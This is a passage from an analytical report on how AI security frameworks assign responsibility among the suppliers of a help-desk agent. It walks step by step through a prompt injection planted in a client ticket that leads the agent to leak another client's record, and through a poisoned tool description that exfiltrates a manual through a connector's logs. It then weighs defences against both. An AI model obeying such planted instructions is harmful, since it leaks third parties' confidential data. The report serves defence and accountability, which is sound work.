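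The tables that assign accountability are less precise. Most of them have five columns, and CoSAI counts five personas when it compares its framework with older ones. Users share a column with the organisation that governs the system, and model serving presumably falls under the single column for cloud and platform providers. The data provider has no column, so if E is a data provider, these tables assign it no duties.

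### Four service types

Responsibilities also depend on the kind of service. CoSAI distinguishes four:

- **AI-SaaS** is a finished application such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.
- **AI-PaaS** offers models as building blocks, as AWS Bedrock and Google Vertex AI do.
- **Agent-PaaS** is a platform for building and running agents, such as CrewAI Enterprise.
- **IaaS** covers cases where the customer installs a model on rented machines.

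Most company systems combine types, so CoSAI suggests choosing a type for each component. D would use the AI-PaaS column for B and the Agent-PaaS column for C.

Microsoft's three-layer table has no equivalent of the Agent-PaaS column. On such a platform, the customer defines the agent's workflows and limits, selects its tools, and writes the rules for when a human steps in. The provider supplies the orchestration engine, connectors, override mechanisms, and monitoring dashboards. This division is more useful for D and C than saying only that the application belongs to the customer.

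CoSAI summarises the split in a service matrix with a customer row and a provider row for each layer. The customer's entries are as follows.

| Layer | AI-SaaS | AI-PaaS | Agent-PaaS | IaaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | Shared | Customer-owned | Customer-owned | Customer-owned |
| AI Information | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| AI Application | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
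| AI Platform | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer-owned |
| AI Model Provider | N/A | Model evaluation | Shared | Customer-owned |

The provider's entry is "provider-managed" in all 20 cells, which CoSAI defines as the provider owning and operating the layer while the customer inherits its controls. In seven of those cells, the customer's entry is "customer-owned", which means that the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. Read literally, the table makes a company that rents bare machines fully accountable for an application that its cloud provider also owns and operates.

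On the most charitable reading, "provider-managed" applies only to the provider's own part of the layer. CoSAI writes elsewhere that customers and providers share responsibility "at the boundary of what is being provided", and its detailed lists for each service type divide responsibility this way. In the platform layer under IaaS, for example, the customer is responsible for the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring, while the provider is responsible for computing, storage and networking.

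Even on this reading, the matrix has problems. An entry that is the same in every cell gives the reader no information. The definition of "customer-owned" would also have to change, because the detailed lists give an IaaS provider some work in the business, information, application and platform layers, such as keeping customers separate from one another. The model layer under IaaS would still not fit. In CoSAI's list, the provider's duties there depend on the source of the model, and a cloud company may supply no part of a model that its customer downloaded from elsewhere. D should therefore use the detailed lists and ignore the provider's row in the matrix.

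### One accountable party per component

CoSAI's central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, to prevent overlaps. Its component tables follow this principle for all 17 components they cover. The end user or its organisation is accountable for seven components, the model provider and the application developer for four each, and the cloud or platform provider and the AI service provider for one each.

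The agentic provider, which is C at the help desk, isn't accountable for any of them. The tables for 12 components include a column for it, and its entry is always "support". That is surprising in a framework meant to address the governance of agents. It also fits poorly with the persona descriptions, which give the agentic provider primary responsibility for safety controls around tool execution.

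Some of the other assignments are difficult to apply. The model provider is accountable for fine-tuning even when the application developer does the work. If D tuned A's model on old tickets, A would be accountable for a process it may never see. Perhaps CoSAI means that A should make the model safe to tune, but the component's name, "Model Fine-tuning & Customization", suggests that it covers the tuning itself. The developer is accountable for the application's design, while the end user or its organisation is responsible for doing the design work. This makes no difference to D, which is both the developer and the user's organisation, but a company that hires a developer wouldn't expect to do the design itself.

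CoSAI also follows the principle less clearly outside the component tables. Where an application uses models from several companies, it makes the "model providers", in the plural, accountable for consistent safety features. Its evidence requirements name two accountable parties for three of the five layers, although each component within a layer could still have its own accountable party. The section on agents assigns the override mechanism to the developer, but the list for Agent-PaaS assigns it to the provider, so D and C could each conclude that the other was building the emergency stop.

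CoSAI also states the principle as one accountable party per *activity*, which is a better rule for cases like this. C can be accountable for supplying a stop function that works, and D for connecting it to the help-desk application and testing it there. Under the same rule, A would be accountable for documenting the model's limits, and D for the data it uses in fine-tuning. But a component can involve many activities, and CoSAI's tables don't list them, so the companies would have to write a table of activities themselves.

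CoSAI provides a prompt that a company can use to have an AI model draft the matrix, with exactly one accountable party per component. The draft would probably satisfy the principle even if the companies named in it had not agreed to their duties.

### Accountability by level of autonomy

CoSAI also varies accountability with the agent's independence from human control. It uses six levels, adapted from SAE J3016, a classification of driving automation.

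| Level | What the human does | What the agent may do | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: No automation | Carries out the work | Supply information | End user or organisation |
| L1: Human-initiated | Starts each action | Take single steps | End user or organisation |
| L2: Human-approved | Reviews and approves plans | Act after approval | Application developer |
| L3: Human-supervised | Monitors actively | Act within guardrails | Application developer |
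| L4: Human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5: Full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Make decisions across domains | Application developer and agentic provider |

The shift makes sense to the extent that accountability follows the ability to prevent a mistake, which a person loses when they go from starting every action to reading a log the next day. It is more debatable at L2, where CoSAI moves accountability from the user's side to the developer even though a human approves the plan before the agent acts. CoSAI explains that the developer has to build the approval process. This protects an employee who approves a harmful plan because the screen described it badly, but also one who approves it without reading it.

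At the help desk, D is both the organisation and the developer, so D alone is accountable from L0 to L3, and C joins only at L4. Suppose D's staff approve every password reset, and D later has them review only exceptions. The agent moves from L2 to L4, and C becomes jointly accountable for its behaviour because of a decision D made alone. CoSAI makes the organisation responsible for classifying its agents and doesn't give the platform a say in the result. L5 is the only level at which it recommends specific contract clauses on the agentic provider's accountability.

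CoSAI gives each agent one level, but D might be better off with a level for each tool. Searching the manuals without supervision is fairly harmless, whereas resetting a password without supervision could give a stranger access to an account. If D classified the agent by its riskiest unsupervised action, D would apply strict oversight to searches that don't need it.

Shared accountability at L4 and L5 also appears to break the rule of one accountable party. The agentic provider "assumes shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour "within its operational domain". If "its" refers to the provider, each company answers for its own domain, with no overlap. But "its" could just as well refer to the agent, in which case both companies answer for the same behaviour.

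The activity version of the principle supports the more charitable reading, because an agent's behaviour results from many activities. At L2 and L3, CoSAI has the agentic provider supply reliable monitoring and enforcement of limits, which the developer then configures. If the same split continued at L4, the provider would be accountable for enforcing a limit and the developer for setting it correctly. At L4 and L5, the organisation stays accountable for the boundaries of the agent's independence, the rules for escalation and the ability to intervene, but CoSAI doesn't say how the provider and developer divide responsibility. If a badly chosen limit and weak enforcement both contributed to an incident, the two could therefore disagree about which caused the harm.

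Agent 3SRM, the Cloud Security Alliance's extension of the AICM to agents, instead introduces an Agent Owner, who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The owner could still require C to do certain work, but it couldn't claim to be less accountable because the agent acted independently. Microsoft likewise tells customers in its training material that they never delegate accountability for how they use the technology. A single owner is easier for someone harmed by an agent to find than two companies that share a duty. However, C may be the only company able to fix the fault, and it has less reason to do so unless D's contract requires it.

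### Controls, tasks and components

The three schemes differ in how D would find who is responsible for a given requirement. Suppose D wants the agent to reset a password only for the employee who requested it. With the AICM, D would find the relevant identity and access management controls and check who owns each one. With Microsoft's table, D would look up who sets the tool's permissions and find that D does.

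In CoSAI's tables, D would look up identity and access management. The tables make the cloud or platform provider responsible for this component and the end user's organisation accountable, so B does the work and D answers for the result. This seems wrong for a permission that only D can change. CoSAI's persona descriptions are more helpful because they have the platform provider supply basic access controls, which its customers use to enforce their own policies. Microsoft and CoSAI both make D answer for the outcome, but D would need the AICM or its own security staff to decide which measure to put in place.

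| | AICM | Microsoft's AI model | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit it assigns | Controls | Tasks | Components, and sometimes activities |
| How many | 247 controls in 18 domains | A short list of tasks in each of three layers | 17 components in the main tables, within five layers |
| Parties | Five roles | Customer and provider | Eight personas, mostly reduced to five columns |
| Basis for the split | Typical owner of each control | Who performs the task, which varies with IaaS, PaaS or SaaS | One accountable party, which varies with the service type and autonomy level |
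| Accountable or responsible | Records who puts the control in place | Uses both words without a consistent distinction | Separates them in the component tables |
| Treatment of agents | A separate extension, Agent 3SRM | A separate AI agent model | Part of the framework |
| Left for the companies to settle | Handoffs within shared controls | Model design and tuning under PaaS; third-party suppliers | The activities within a component; the agent's behaviour at L4 and L5 |

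## Who is responsible for an injected instruction?

Responsibility for an injected instruction is harder to assign than responsibility for a permission. The person who writes the instruction works for none of the companies in the matrix, and it passes through several companies' software before it does harm. Each of those companies has a chance to stop it, as one attack on the help-desk agent shows.

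### A ticket with instructions in it

Suppose some of the tickets come from D's clients. ("Client" here means a company that buys from D, because the frameworks use "customer" for D itself.) One client opens a ticket about a login error and, below the description, adds a paragraph addressed to any automated assistant that reads the ticket. The paragraph asks the assistant to find the latest ticket from another client, a dental practice, and paste it in full as a reply, so that support can rule out a duplicate fault.

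The attack can succeed even though the agent has no e-mail tool, because the connector can update every ticket and D's ticketing system e-mails each new reply to whoever opened the ticket.

1. The ticketing system stores the ticket. Nobody at D has read it yet.
2. An employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's tickets. D's application checks her login and passes the request to C.
3. C sends the input to B, A's model requests a ticket search, and E's connector returns six tickets, including the attacker's.
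4. C adds the tickets to the input and sends everything to B again. The model follows the planted paragraph and requests a second search, for the dental practice.
5. C checks that D's settings allow searches, which they do. E's connector returns the practice's ticket, with a contact name, a phone number and details of its network.
6. The model requests a reply on the attacker's ticket containing that text. C allows the call, E's connector posts the reply, and the ticketing system e-mails it to the attacker.
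7. The model writes the summary. The employee sees nothing unusual unless she opens the ticket or the record of the run.

| Company | Where it could stop the attack | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| D | Step 1, by screening new tickets | A filter or a person able to spot the paragraph |
| B | Step 4, by filtering the model's input | A filter able to spot the paragraph without knowing D's business |
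| A | Step 4, by training the model to ignore instructions in tool results | Training that works on wording the model has never seen |
| C | Step 4, by marking the tickets as data; steps 5 and 6, by refusing a tool call | A model that respects the marks; a rule from D about which calls to refuse |
| E | Steps 5 and 6, by limiting what the connector's account can read or post | A connector that offers narrower accounts |
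| D | Steps 5 and 6, by setting those limits or requiring approval | Settings that C and E support |

Up to step 4, every defence depends on a person, a filter or the model recognising the paragraph as an attack. This is difficult because the paragraph contains no malicious code, and checking for duplicates is a normal part of support work. At step 6, a fixed rule can stop the attack without anyone recognising it. For example, C could refuse to post a reply once the agent has read tickets from more than one client in the same run. This would not affect the employee, who only wanted a summary.

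### The AICM's controls

Version 1.1 of the AICM covers this attack in several controls. The table below lists the most relevant ones and the roles that the implementation guidelines address.

| Control | Specification | Roles addressed |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-09 Input Validation | Validate, filter, modify or block input "against adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour" | CSP, MP, OSP, AP |
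| AIS-10 Output Validation | The same for output | CSP, MP, OSP, AP |
| AIS-11 Agents Security Boundaries | "Establish security boundaries for agents" | All five |
| AIS-15 Prompt Differentiation | Enable the model to "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions" | CSP, MP, OSP, AP |
| MDS-06 Adversarial Attack Analysis | Assess the adversarial threats specific to each model | MP, AP |
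| MDS-07 Model Hardening | Harden the model against the attacks that the analysis identifies | MP |

These roles aren't necessarily the owners, so D should check the ownership column in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) before naming an owner in a contract. D should also cite the matrix version. In Open Security Architecture's list of version 1.0.3, AIS-08 is input validation and AIS-09 is output validation. If a contract requires "AIS-09" without a version number, C could validate the model's inputs when D meant its outputs, or the reverse.

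AIS-09 covers the arrival of the ticket, because its shared guidance applies to all input sources, including data feeds, and therefore to text from a connector. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), which apply to D's role, are narrower. They list user inputs, authentication data and the application's own interfaces, and give cross-site scripting and SQL injection as examples of adversarial patterns. In these older attacks, somebody types program code or database commands into a web form. Software can detect or neutralise such code by its syntax, but the attacker's paragraph is ordinary English. For model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance's examples are data poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers). A and D could each work through the examples for their own role without testing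 any tickets.

AIS-10 has a similar weakness. The harmful output in this attack is a tool call, which goes to C's software and never appears on the employee's screen. AIS-10's examples for the application provider are user-facing data, responses from interfaces and application outputs. A tool call is arguably an application output, but a company that skims the list may check the summary and miss the reply.

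AIS-15 comes closest to addressing the cause of prompt injection. Bregkou singles it out as a prompt injection control and counts it among seven AI-specific controls that go beyond AIUC-1. The shared guidance suggests putting fixed markers around each kind of text, labelling data, and using standard templates. The Cloud Security Alliance has the application provider tag what users type, and its guidelines for OSPs cover inputs that pass between components.

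In this attack, D's tag would enclose the employee's harmless request. The ticket arrives through the connector, so C would have to mark it as data. C could then show an assessor that it marks every ticket, but the marks work only if the model treats marked text as data, which depends largely on how A trained it.

MDS-07 is the only control in the table whose guidelines address a single role. The Cloud Security Alliance gives no shared guidance for it because hardening a model requires access to its weights. A should add adversarial examples to the training data, run stress tests, and regularly evaluate the model against known attacks. The Alliance also makes the model provider responsible for defining and enforcing system prompts, although D writes the system prompt at the help desk.

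Under MDS-06, A and D should score the vulnerabilities they find by likelihood and impact, and report on their testing at least once a year. The guidance has no pass mark and no provision for giving the report to companies that build on the model. A could therefore follow all of it, and D might still not know how often an injection succeeds.

The controls that limit the agent's actions apply to steps 5 and 6. Under AIS-11, every party should restrict an agent to the information it needs, and the OSP should block work that breaks the rules and raise an alert. The guidance also suggests decoys. If D added a fake client to the ticketing system, D could detect an attacker who asked for every client's record, but not one who asked only for a particular dental practice's record.

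Sandboxing, which AIS-13 requires for tools and plugins, would do little here because it isolates a tool from systems it shouldn't reach, and E's connector reads and posts only what its account permits.

SEF-03 requires all five roles to have an incident response plan that covers prompt injection, in case the e-mail does go out. The AICM therefore gives every company in the help-desk example except E something to do about the ticket. It doesn't establish which company's failure matters most if they all act and the record still leaks.

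### Microsoft's two safety systems

Microsoft's overview of shared responsibility describes separate safety systems for the platform and the application. The platform's system filters "potentially harmful instructions" going into the model and harmful content coming out. Microsoft says this system must cover categories including hate and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules).

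The application's system inspects the metaprompt, Microsoft's term for the text the application sends to the model. It also inspects the application's interactions with plugins, data connectors and other AI applications.

Microsoft doesn't use the term "prompt injection" in this overview, though it refers readers to outside lists of attacks, such as the top ten for language model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The omission matters most for the platform, where a filter built to catch hate and attempts to break safety rules could miss the planted paragraph, which contains neither. The application's system fits this attack better, because the ticket is part of the metaprompt and the reply goes through a data connector. Under PaaS, the customer is responsible for that system, so D does most of the work of stopping it.

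Microsoft's guide to securing AI on Azure does name prompt injection, and it gives D more to work with. Microsoft recommends:

- filtering inputs for injection attempts as well as jailbreaks;
- writing a system prompt that makes the model put system instructions ahead of user input;
- "spotlighting", which means marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions;
- Prompt Shields, a Microsoft product that detects attacks in prompts;
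- regular testing against known attacks before deployment;
- human approval for high-risk operations, such as external data transfers.

Human approval could stop the attack at step 6, but only if D realises that posting a reply is an external data transfer. D might not, because the tool appears only to update a ticket in D's own system. The guide contains no figures on how many injections any of these measures stop.

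### CoSAI's four accountable parties

CoSAI's hypothetical chatbot leak closely resembles the help-desk attack, because it starts with a prompt injection that gets past the chatbot's guardrails and reaches a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability among four parties.

| Party | What it is accountable for | Help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting known weaknesses | A |
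| Cloud or platform provider | Infrastructure protections that contain the damage, such as isolating customers from each other | B |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input validation and data access controls | D |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may access, and incident response | D |

CoSAI argues that this changes the question from whose fault the leak was to which layer's controls failed and who must fix each one. The new question is better because an attack can succeed through several failures at once. At the help desk, A's model followed the paragraph and D's permissions let it fetch and send the record, so each company has something to fix and isn't excused by the other's failure.

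The split is less helpful for B and C, in the middle of the system. CoSAI's example has no agentic platform, so it gives C no share of the accountability, even though C's software handled all three tool calls. B's share is isolation, which keeps D's data away from B's other customers. That wouldn't have helped here, because the attacker and the dental practice are both clients of D and their tickets are in the same system.

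A's share is hard to enforce because CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility to injected instructions but doesn't set an acceptable level. If A documents that its model sometimes follows injected instructions, it has met the duty to disclose, but D cannot tell whether A has also met the duty to prevent.

CoSAI's component tables also leave it unclear who is accountable for a filter that scans tickets for injected instructions, because the filter could belong to either of two components. The model provider is accountable for "Content Filtering & Moderation", with the end user or its organisation responsible for the work. The application developer is accountable for "Application Safety Systems". The chatbot example supports holding the developer accountable, which makes more sense because A never sees D's settings.

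### Who answers for the ticket's text?

A second CoSAI table covers text more specifically. It lists who is responsible for the "state" of each kind of prompt, and the responsible party varies with the service type.

| Prompt type | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
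| Agent planning prompts | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Tool-calling prompts | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Multi-step orchestration | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
| Model safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

This is the right kind of table for prompt injection because its rows cover text rather than machines. It also gives C a clear role under PaaS. But it has no row for tool output, which is how the attacker's paragraph reached the model.

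D could fit the ticket into one of the existing rows. A client typed it into a form, so it might be user input, which is the customer's responsibility in every column. The agent fetched it from a store of records, so it might be a retrieved document, which is "shared" under PaaS. It came back from a tool call, so D might argue that it belongs with the tool-calling prompts, which are C's responsibility. So D, C or both could be responsible for the same paragraph, depending on the row.

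The retrieved-documents row is probably the best fit, but it is the only entry in the table that doesn't identify a party. CoSAI doesn't explain how the two sides share the work, and its framework defines "shared" only in general terms, as both sides having "defined, complementary obligations". A sensible division would be for D to decide which tickets the agent may retrieve and for C to keep the retrieved text separate from instructions.

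Making the customer responsible for user input is reasonable when the user is an employee, because D can train and discipline her. But D can't control what a stranger writes, so it can only decide how much of that text reaches the agent and what the agent may do afterwards.

CoSAI does cover tool outputs in its guidance on systems with several agents, where tool outputs and retrieved documents that pass between agents need the same governance controls as direct user data. The agentic platform (C) supplies the controls on communication, and the application developer (D) configures them. Applying the same rule to a single agent would fill the gap in the prompt table. The platform would provide a way to label and restrict tool output, and the developer would choose the restrictions.

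### Can any party keep injections out?

All three frameworks assume that somebody can filter injected instructions or train a model to ignore them. Tests of these defences are informative only if the attacker can adapt, because a real attacker can change the wording after a failed attempt. A test that uses a fixed list of known attacks shows only whether a defence stops those attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The creators of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and put far more effort into them, using several kinds of automated optimisation and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They also defeated Spotlighting,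 a method Microsoft recommends.

These results show that D shouldn't rely on a supplier's claim of near-zero failures if the supplier tested only against a fixed list. They don't show that the defences are useless, because the attacker at the help desk probably has fewer resources than a research team and can't see how C marks the tickets or how B's filter scores them. But he gets an e-mail when an attack succeeds, and he can easily try again by opening another ticket.

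Model developers have begun to publish results for repeated attempts. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests with an adaptive attacker. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, about 18% of single attempts succeeded. With up to 200 attempts, the success rate rose to about 79% without the safeguards and 57% with them. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

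Anthropic has released newer models since then, so these figures aren't a guide to the current rate. They do show how much the result depends on the test, since the same model went from no successful attacks to a large majority succeeding when the task and tools changed. Neither test closely resembles a help desk that reads tickets, so D couldn't estimate its own risk from either figure.

On this evidence, no company in the help-desk example can promise that the agent will never follow an injected instruction. A company can meet a duty to "validate input" or "distinguish instructions from data" if that means taking reasonable measures, but it will eventually fail if the duty means preventing every injection.

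### A measured failure rate or limits on the damage

One response is to make A accountable for its model's residual rate, which is the share of injection attempts that still succeed with its defences in place. A would measure this rate and report it for each version of the model. A is the natural choice because only a company with access to the weights can train the model to resist injections. It can also spread the cost of expensive tests over all its customers, while D would struggle to pay for them alone.

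The frameworks already contain parts of this. The AICM's MDS-06 requires A to assess attacks on its model, and CoSAI includes red-team results (findings from simulated attacks) in the minimum evidence a buyer should obtain from a model provider. But the frameworks lack an agreed test. To be useful to D, the report would have to state whether the attacker could adapt, how many attempts they had, which tools the agent used and which safeguards were on. D could then compare models and notice if a new version was worse than the last.

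The residual rate would also give A a reason to improve, because a model with a poor rate would lose business if buyers compared rates. At present, A can satisfy much of its share of responsibility by documenting that injection is a known weakness.

But a rate is a limited basis for assigning responsibility. It describes the test set-up, and D's agent has different tools and text. A could also train its model to do well on the test without making it much safer elsewhere. Even a truly low rate would do little to protect the dental practice, since the attacker can keep trying and needs only one successful ticket to leak its record. Combining this rate with the failure rates of filters and other defences is a separate calculation.

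The other response is to assume that some injections will succeed and make D accountable for limiting their effects. D knows which records are sensitive and decides what the agent may do with them. D has at least three options for the ticket attack.

| Limit | Effect on the attack | Cost to D |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a read-only account when it writes summaries | It can fetch the practice's ticket but can't post a reply | D has to run separate set-ups for reading and replying |
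| Block replies after the agent has read several clients' tickets | C refuses the call at step 6 | Some legitimate replies need a person |
| Have an employee approve every reply | She can see the practice's details before they go out | Slower work, and she may approve without reading |

The read-only account and the block on replies work even against wording that nobody has anticipated, which is a major advantage over a filter. The AICM also has controls that support limits like these. Open Security Architecture's list of version 1.0.3 includes least privilege (IAM-05), agent access restriction (IAM-19) and human supervision (GRC-15). An assessor can also check these limits more directly than input validation, by trying to post a reply from an account that shouldn't be able to.

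Stopping the agent after it has acted is a weaker option. CoSAI's sample table of human interventions lists an immediate halt for a safety violation, with a response time of about ten seconds. At the help desk, the ticketing system could send the e-mail before anyone noticed a violation.

The argument against giving all this to D is that D can't do it alone. If E's connector offers only one account with full access, D can't make it read-only. If C's platform can't keep track of which tickets the agent has read, D can't block replies on that basis. D may also be a small company that has to give up useful features because its suppliers' products are weak. C and E should therefore be responsible for providing the limits, and D should be accountable for choosing them and switching them on. D would then have a good reason to reject a connector that can't be restricted.

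D is likely to face the complaints in any case. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot gave him information that contradicted the airline's policy. That case involved no injection, but the company that put the chatbot in front of customers paid. The dental practice also has a relationship with D, and probably not with A, B, C or E.

Limiting the agent's tools doesn't prevent every harm from an injected instruction. Without any extra permission, the agent could still leave an urgent ticket out of the summary or describe a dangerous attachment as safe, and the employee might act on what she read. D can reduce this risk by having staff check important tickets themselves, but the risk depends mostly on how well A's model resists injections.

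Both duties are therefore worth assigning, and they don't conflict. If D could get only one into its contracts and settings, the limits would protect the dental practice better than a published rate, because they hold even when the model fails. The rate would help D with decisions the limits don't settle, such as whether to let employees rely on the agent's summaries without opening the tickets.

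## Who is responsible for the integrity of a tool?

Limits on an agent's actions work only if its tools do what D expects. D can stop the agent from posting replies, but that won't help if the tool the agent uses to search tickets has started collecting D's data. E supplies the connector, C loads it into the agent and D approved it, so any of the three could be responsible for noticing a change. Who can notice it depends on whether the change is in the tool's description, code or output.

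### The description

A tool's description is text that the model reads, so anyone who can edit it can add instructions for the agent. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The instructions can also involve other tools. For example, the description of a ticket search tool could tell the agent to look something up in D's manuals first.

D can catch a tool description that is harmful from the start by reading the whole description before approving the tool, not just the tool's name and short summary. Software can help by scanning descriptions for commands. Microsoft recommends its Prompt Shields product for finding "imperative language that does not belong in a documentation field". But harmless descriptions also contain commands, such as "always include the ticket number", so the scanner has to distinguish instructions for using the tool properly from harmful commands.

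Changes made after D approves the connector are easier to catch. C can save a copy of the description at approval and compare it with the one E's server sends each time. If they differ, C can keep using the old text, or switch the tool off, until somebody at D has read the new one. This is a form of version pinning, which means keeping the agent on a version that D has approved. Like the limits on replies, it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, and it is practical because a description should rarely change.

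Pinning also has drawbacks. If E renames a field in its connector and updates the description to match, an agent still using the old description will make calls that fail. E may also edit its descriptions often for harmless reasons, and D's reviewers could get used to approving the changes without reading them.

### The code

The connector's code could be malicious because E is dishonest, an attacker has broken into E's systems, or E used a software library that someone else had tampered with. Publisher verification (checking who offers the connector) protects D from an impostor using E's name, but not from E itself or from someone who has stolen a developer's account at E.

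A digital signature ties code to its publisher. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the publisher signed this exact file. If an attacker alters the file on a download site, the check fails.

A valid signature doesn't show that the code was safe when E signed it. If a dishonest developer adds harmful code before E signs the release, the signature will still be valid. Signing the code also can't show whether the tool's output is safe to read, because the connector produces that output later, from tickets that strangers wrote. A genuine connector will deliver a ticket even if it contains planted instructions. E could also sign every response, but D would learn only that the response came from E's server.

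Sandboxing keeps malicious code away from other systems, but only the company that runs the code can sandbox it. C can sandbox a connector that runs on C's platform. E's connector runs on E's machines, so neither C nor D can sandbox it. They also can't check a signature, because they never receive a file.

### The output

A tampered connector could invent tickets, leave some out, or add instructions for the model. C can validate the structure of the connector's output by checking that each ticket has the expected fields, that the ticket numbers are numbers, and that nothing is unusually long. D can check the output's accuracy by comparing a sample with the tickets in its own ticketing system, which D can open without E's connector.

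These checks would catch a crude forgery, but not an instruction in the body of a ticket, where any text is valid. So D still needs limits on what the agent can do after reading the ticket.

The table shows who could carry out each check on E's connector, given that E hosts it.

| Check | What it protects against | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher verification | A fake connector under E's name | D, or C if it keeps a catalogue of tools |
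| Code signing | Alteration of the code after E signs it | E, on its own servers |
| Version pinning | Unnoticed changes | C for the description; E for the code |
| Review of changed descriptions | New instructions to the agent | D, if C shows it the change |
| Sandboxing | Malicious code reaching other systems | E |
| Output validation | Malformed or inaccurate data | C for structure; D for accuracy |

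### A description that changes after approval

Suppose E's ticket search accepts keywords and an optional note. The connector logs the note so that E's support staff can trace problems. An attacker takes over the account of a developer at E who can edit tool descriptions and read those logs.

1. D reads the description of the ticket search and approves the connector.
2. Three months later, the attacker adds a paragraph to the description. It tells the agent to look up D's manual on remote access before each search and copy it into the note, supposedly to improve the results. The connector's name and code stay the same.
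3. C retrieves the list of tools from E's server and passes the new description to the model without comparing it with the old one.
4. An employee asks whether anyone else's printer has stopped working. The model requests the manual, and D's own search tool returns it.
5. The model requests a ticket search for "printer", with the manual in the note. C allows the call because D's settings permit ticket searches.
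6. The connector logs the note and returns genuine tickets. The employee gets a correct answer, and the attacker reads the manual in E's logs.

The attack on the dental practice's record worked only when the agent read one particular ticket. This attack can work in any run, because C includes the tool descriptions in the model's input each time. The limits that would have protected the practice, a read-only account and an employee who approves replies, don't help here because the agent posts no reply.

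Most of the checks in the table would also pass, because E is the real publisher, its code is unaltered, and the tickets are accurate. C could stop the attack at step 3 by comparing the descriptions, or at step 5 with a rule that blocks calls to other companies if they contain text from D's manuals.

D could easily miss the need for that rule if it assessed its tools separately, because a search of manuals and a search of tickets both look fairly harmless. Microsoft warns in its guidance on agents' identities and permissions that an agent with access to e-mail, files, tickets and code may look low-risk at each connection, yet be able to combine them in ways nobody authorised. It recommends analysing an agent's permissions together.

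### Microsoft's invoice example

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft's incident response team described a similar attack, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026). In Microsoft's example, a finance team uses Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, to make an agent that helps analysts with suppliers' invoices. The agent connects to a database of approved suppliers, to Outlook, and to another company's MCP server, which checks bank details. The team's service owner approves that server, but nobody does a separate security review.

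A developer then updates the server. The tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its description now contains an instruction to retrieve the last 30 unpaid invoices and send a summary of them with the bank details, as if a fraud check required it. The instruction is buried in what looks like formatting advice. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent complies. The server replies that the details are valid and sends the summary to the attacker. Each of the agent's actions is within its normal permissions, so the default settings may not produce an alert.

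Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and doesn't identify a victim. It credits Invariant Labs with first disclosing the techniques in April 2025 and reports that they were used in 2026 against a growing range of company agents, but gives no number of cases. The example is therefore better evidence that the attack is possible than that it is common. Besides the changed description, the server accepted an extra piece of data and forwarded it to the attacker, so its code was probably malicious too.

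### What the customer's administrators have to do

Microsoft gives nearly all the defensive work to the customer. Administrators should:

- keep a list of approved MCP publishers and servers;
- turn off the setting that allows every tool on a server, and enable only those the agent needs;
- record an owner for each third-party server before the agent uses it in production;
- read descriptions during security reviews, and review changes to them as carefully as changes to a system prompt;
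- scan descriptions and tool responses for suspicious instructions;
- block sensitive data in the requests that the agent sends to tools;
- require a person's approval for high-impact actions, such as sharing data outside the company;
- monitor the agent for unusual behaviour, such as contact with a new address.

TechRepublic adds that when a company deploys the agent, it should also record each tool's permissions and schema, which defines the data the tool accepts. The recorded schema might have revealed the new field in the invoice example, but it wouldn't have revealed the help desk attack, because the attacker used a field that already existed.

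The list is consistent with Microsoft's general responsibility model, in which plugins belong to the application layer and a customer that builds its own agent has to configure them. The finance team built its own agent and chose the server.

Making the customer review changes is reasonable, because the finance team knows that a bank-details check doesn't need a summary of unpaid invoices. But the customer can't review a change it doesn't know about. Microsoft notes that a new description takes effect without further review in configurations where it doesn't trigger re-approval. Someone has to build that trigger into the platform, and at the help desk only C can do that. Microsoft's advice would be stronger if it made the platform responsible for detecting changes and holding them back by default. Its list also relies heavily on other Microsoft products, which a small company may not have.

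The publisher of the server has no duties on this list. Under Microsoft's guidance on identities, however, each tool should check on every call that the agent has permission for what it requests, rather than rely on the orchestration layer to check. E's connector should therefore check which tickets the agent may read. This would limit some attacks, but not the theft of the manual, because the agent had permission to search tickets.

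A tool can carry annotations, which are labels such as one declaring that it only reads data. According to TechRepublic, the MCP specification requires clients, such as C's software, to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A similar rule for tool descriptions wouldn't have protected D, because D and C already trusted E's server when the attacker changed it.

### The AICM's controls on suppliers and tools

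Several AICM controls apply to E's connector. The table is based on the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for version 1.1. As with the prompt injection controls, the roles that the guidelines address don't necessarily own the controls.

| Control | What it requires | Roles addressed |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-11 Agents Security Boundaries | Security boundaries for agents | All five |
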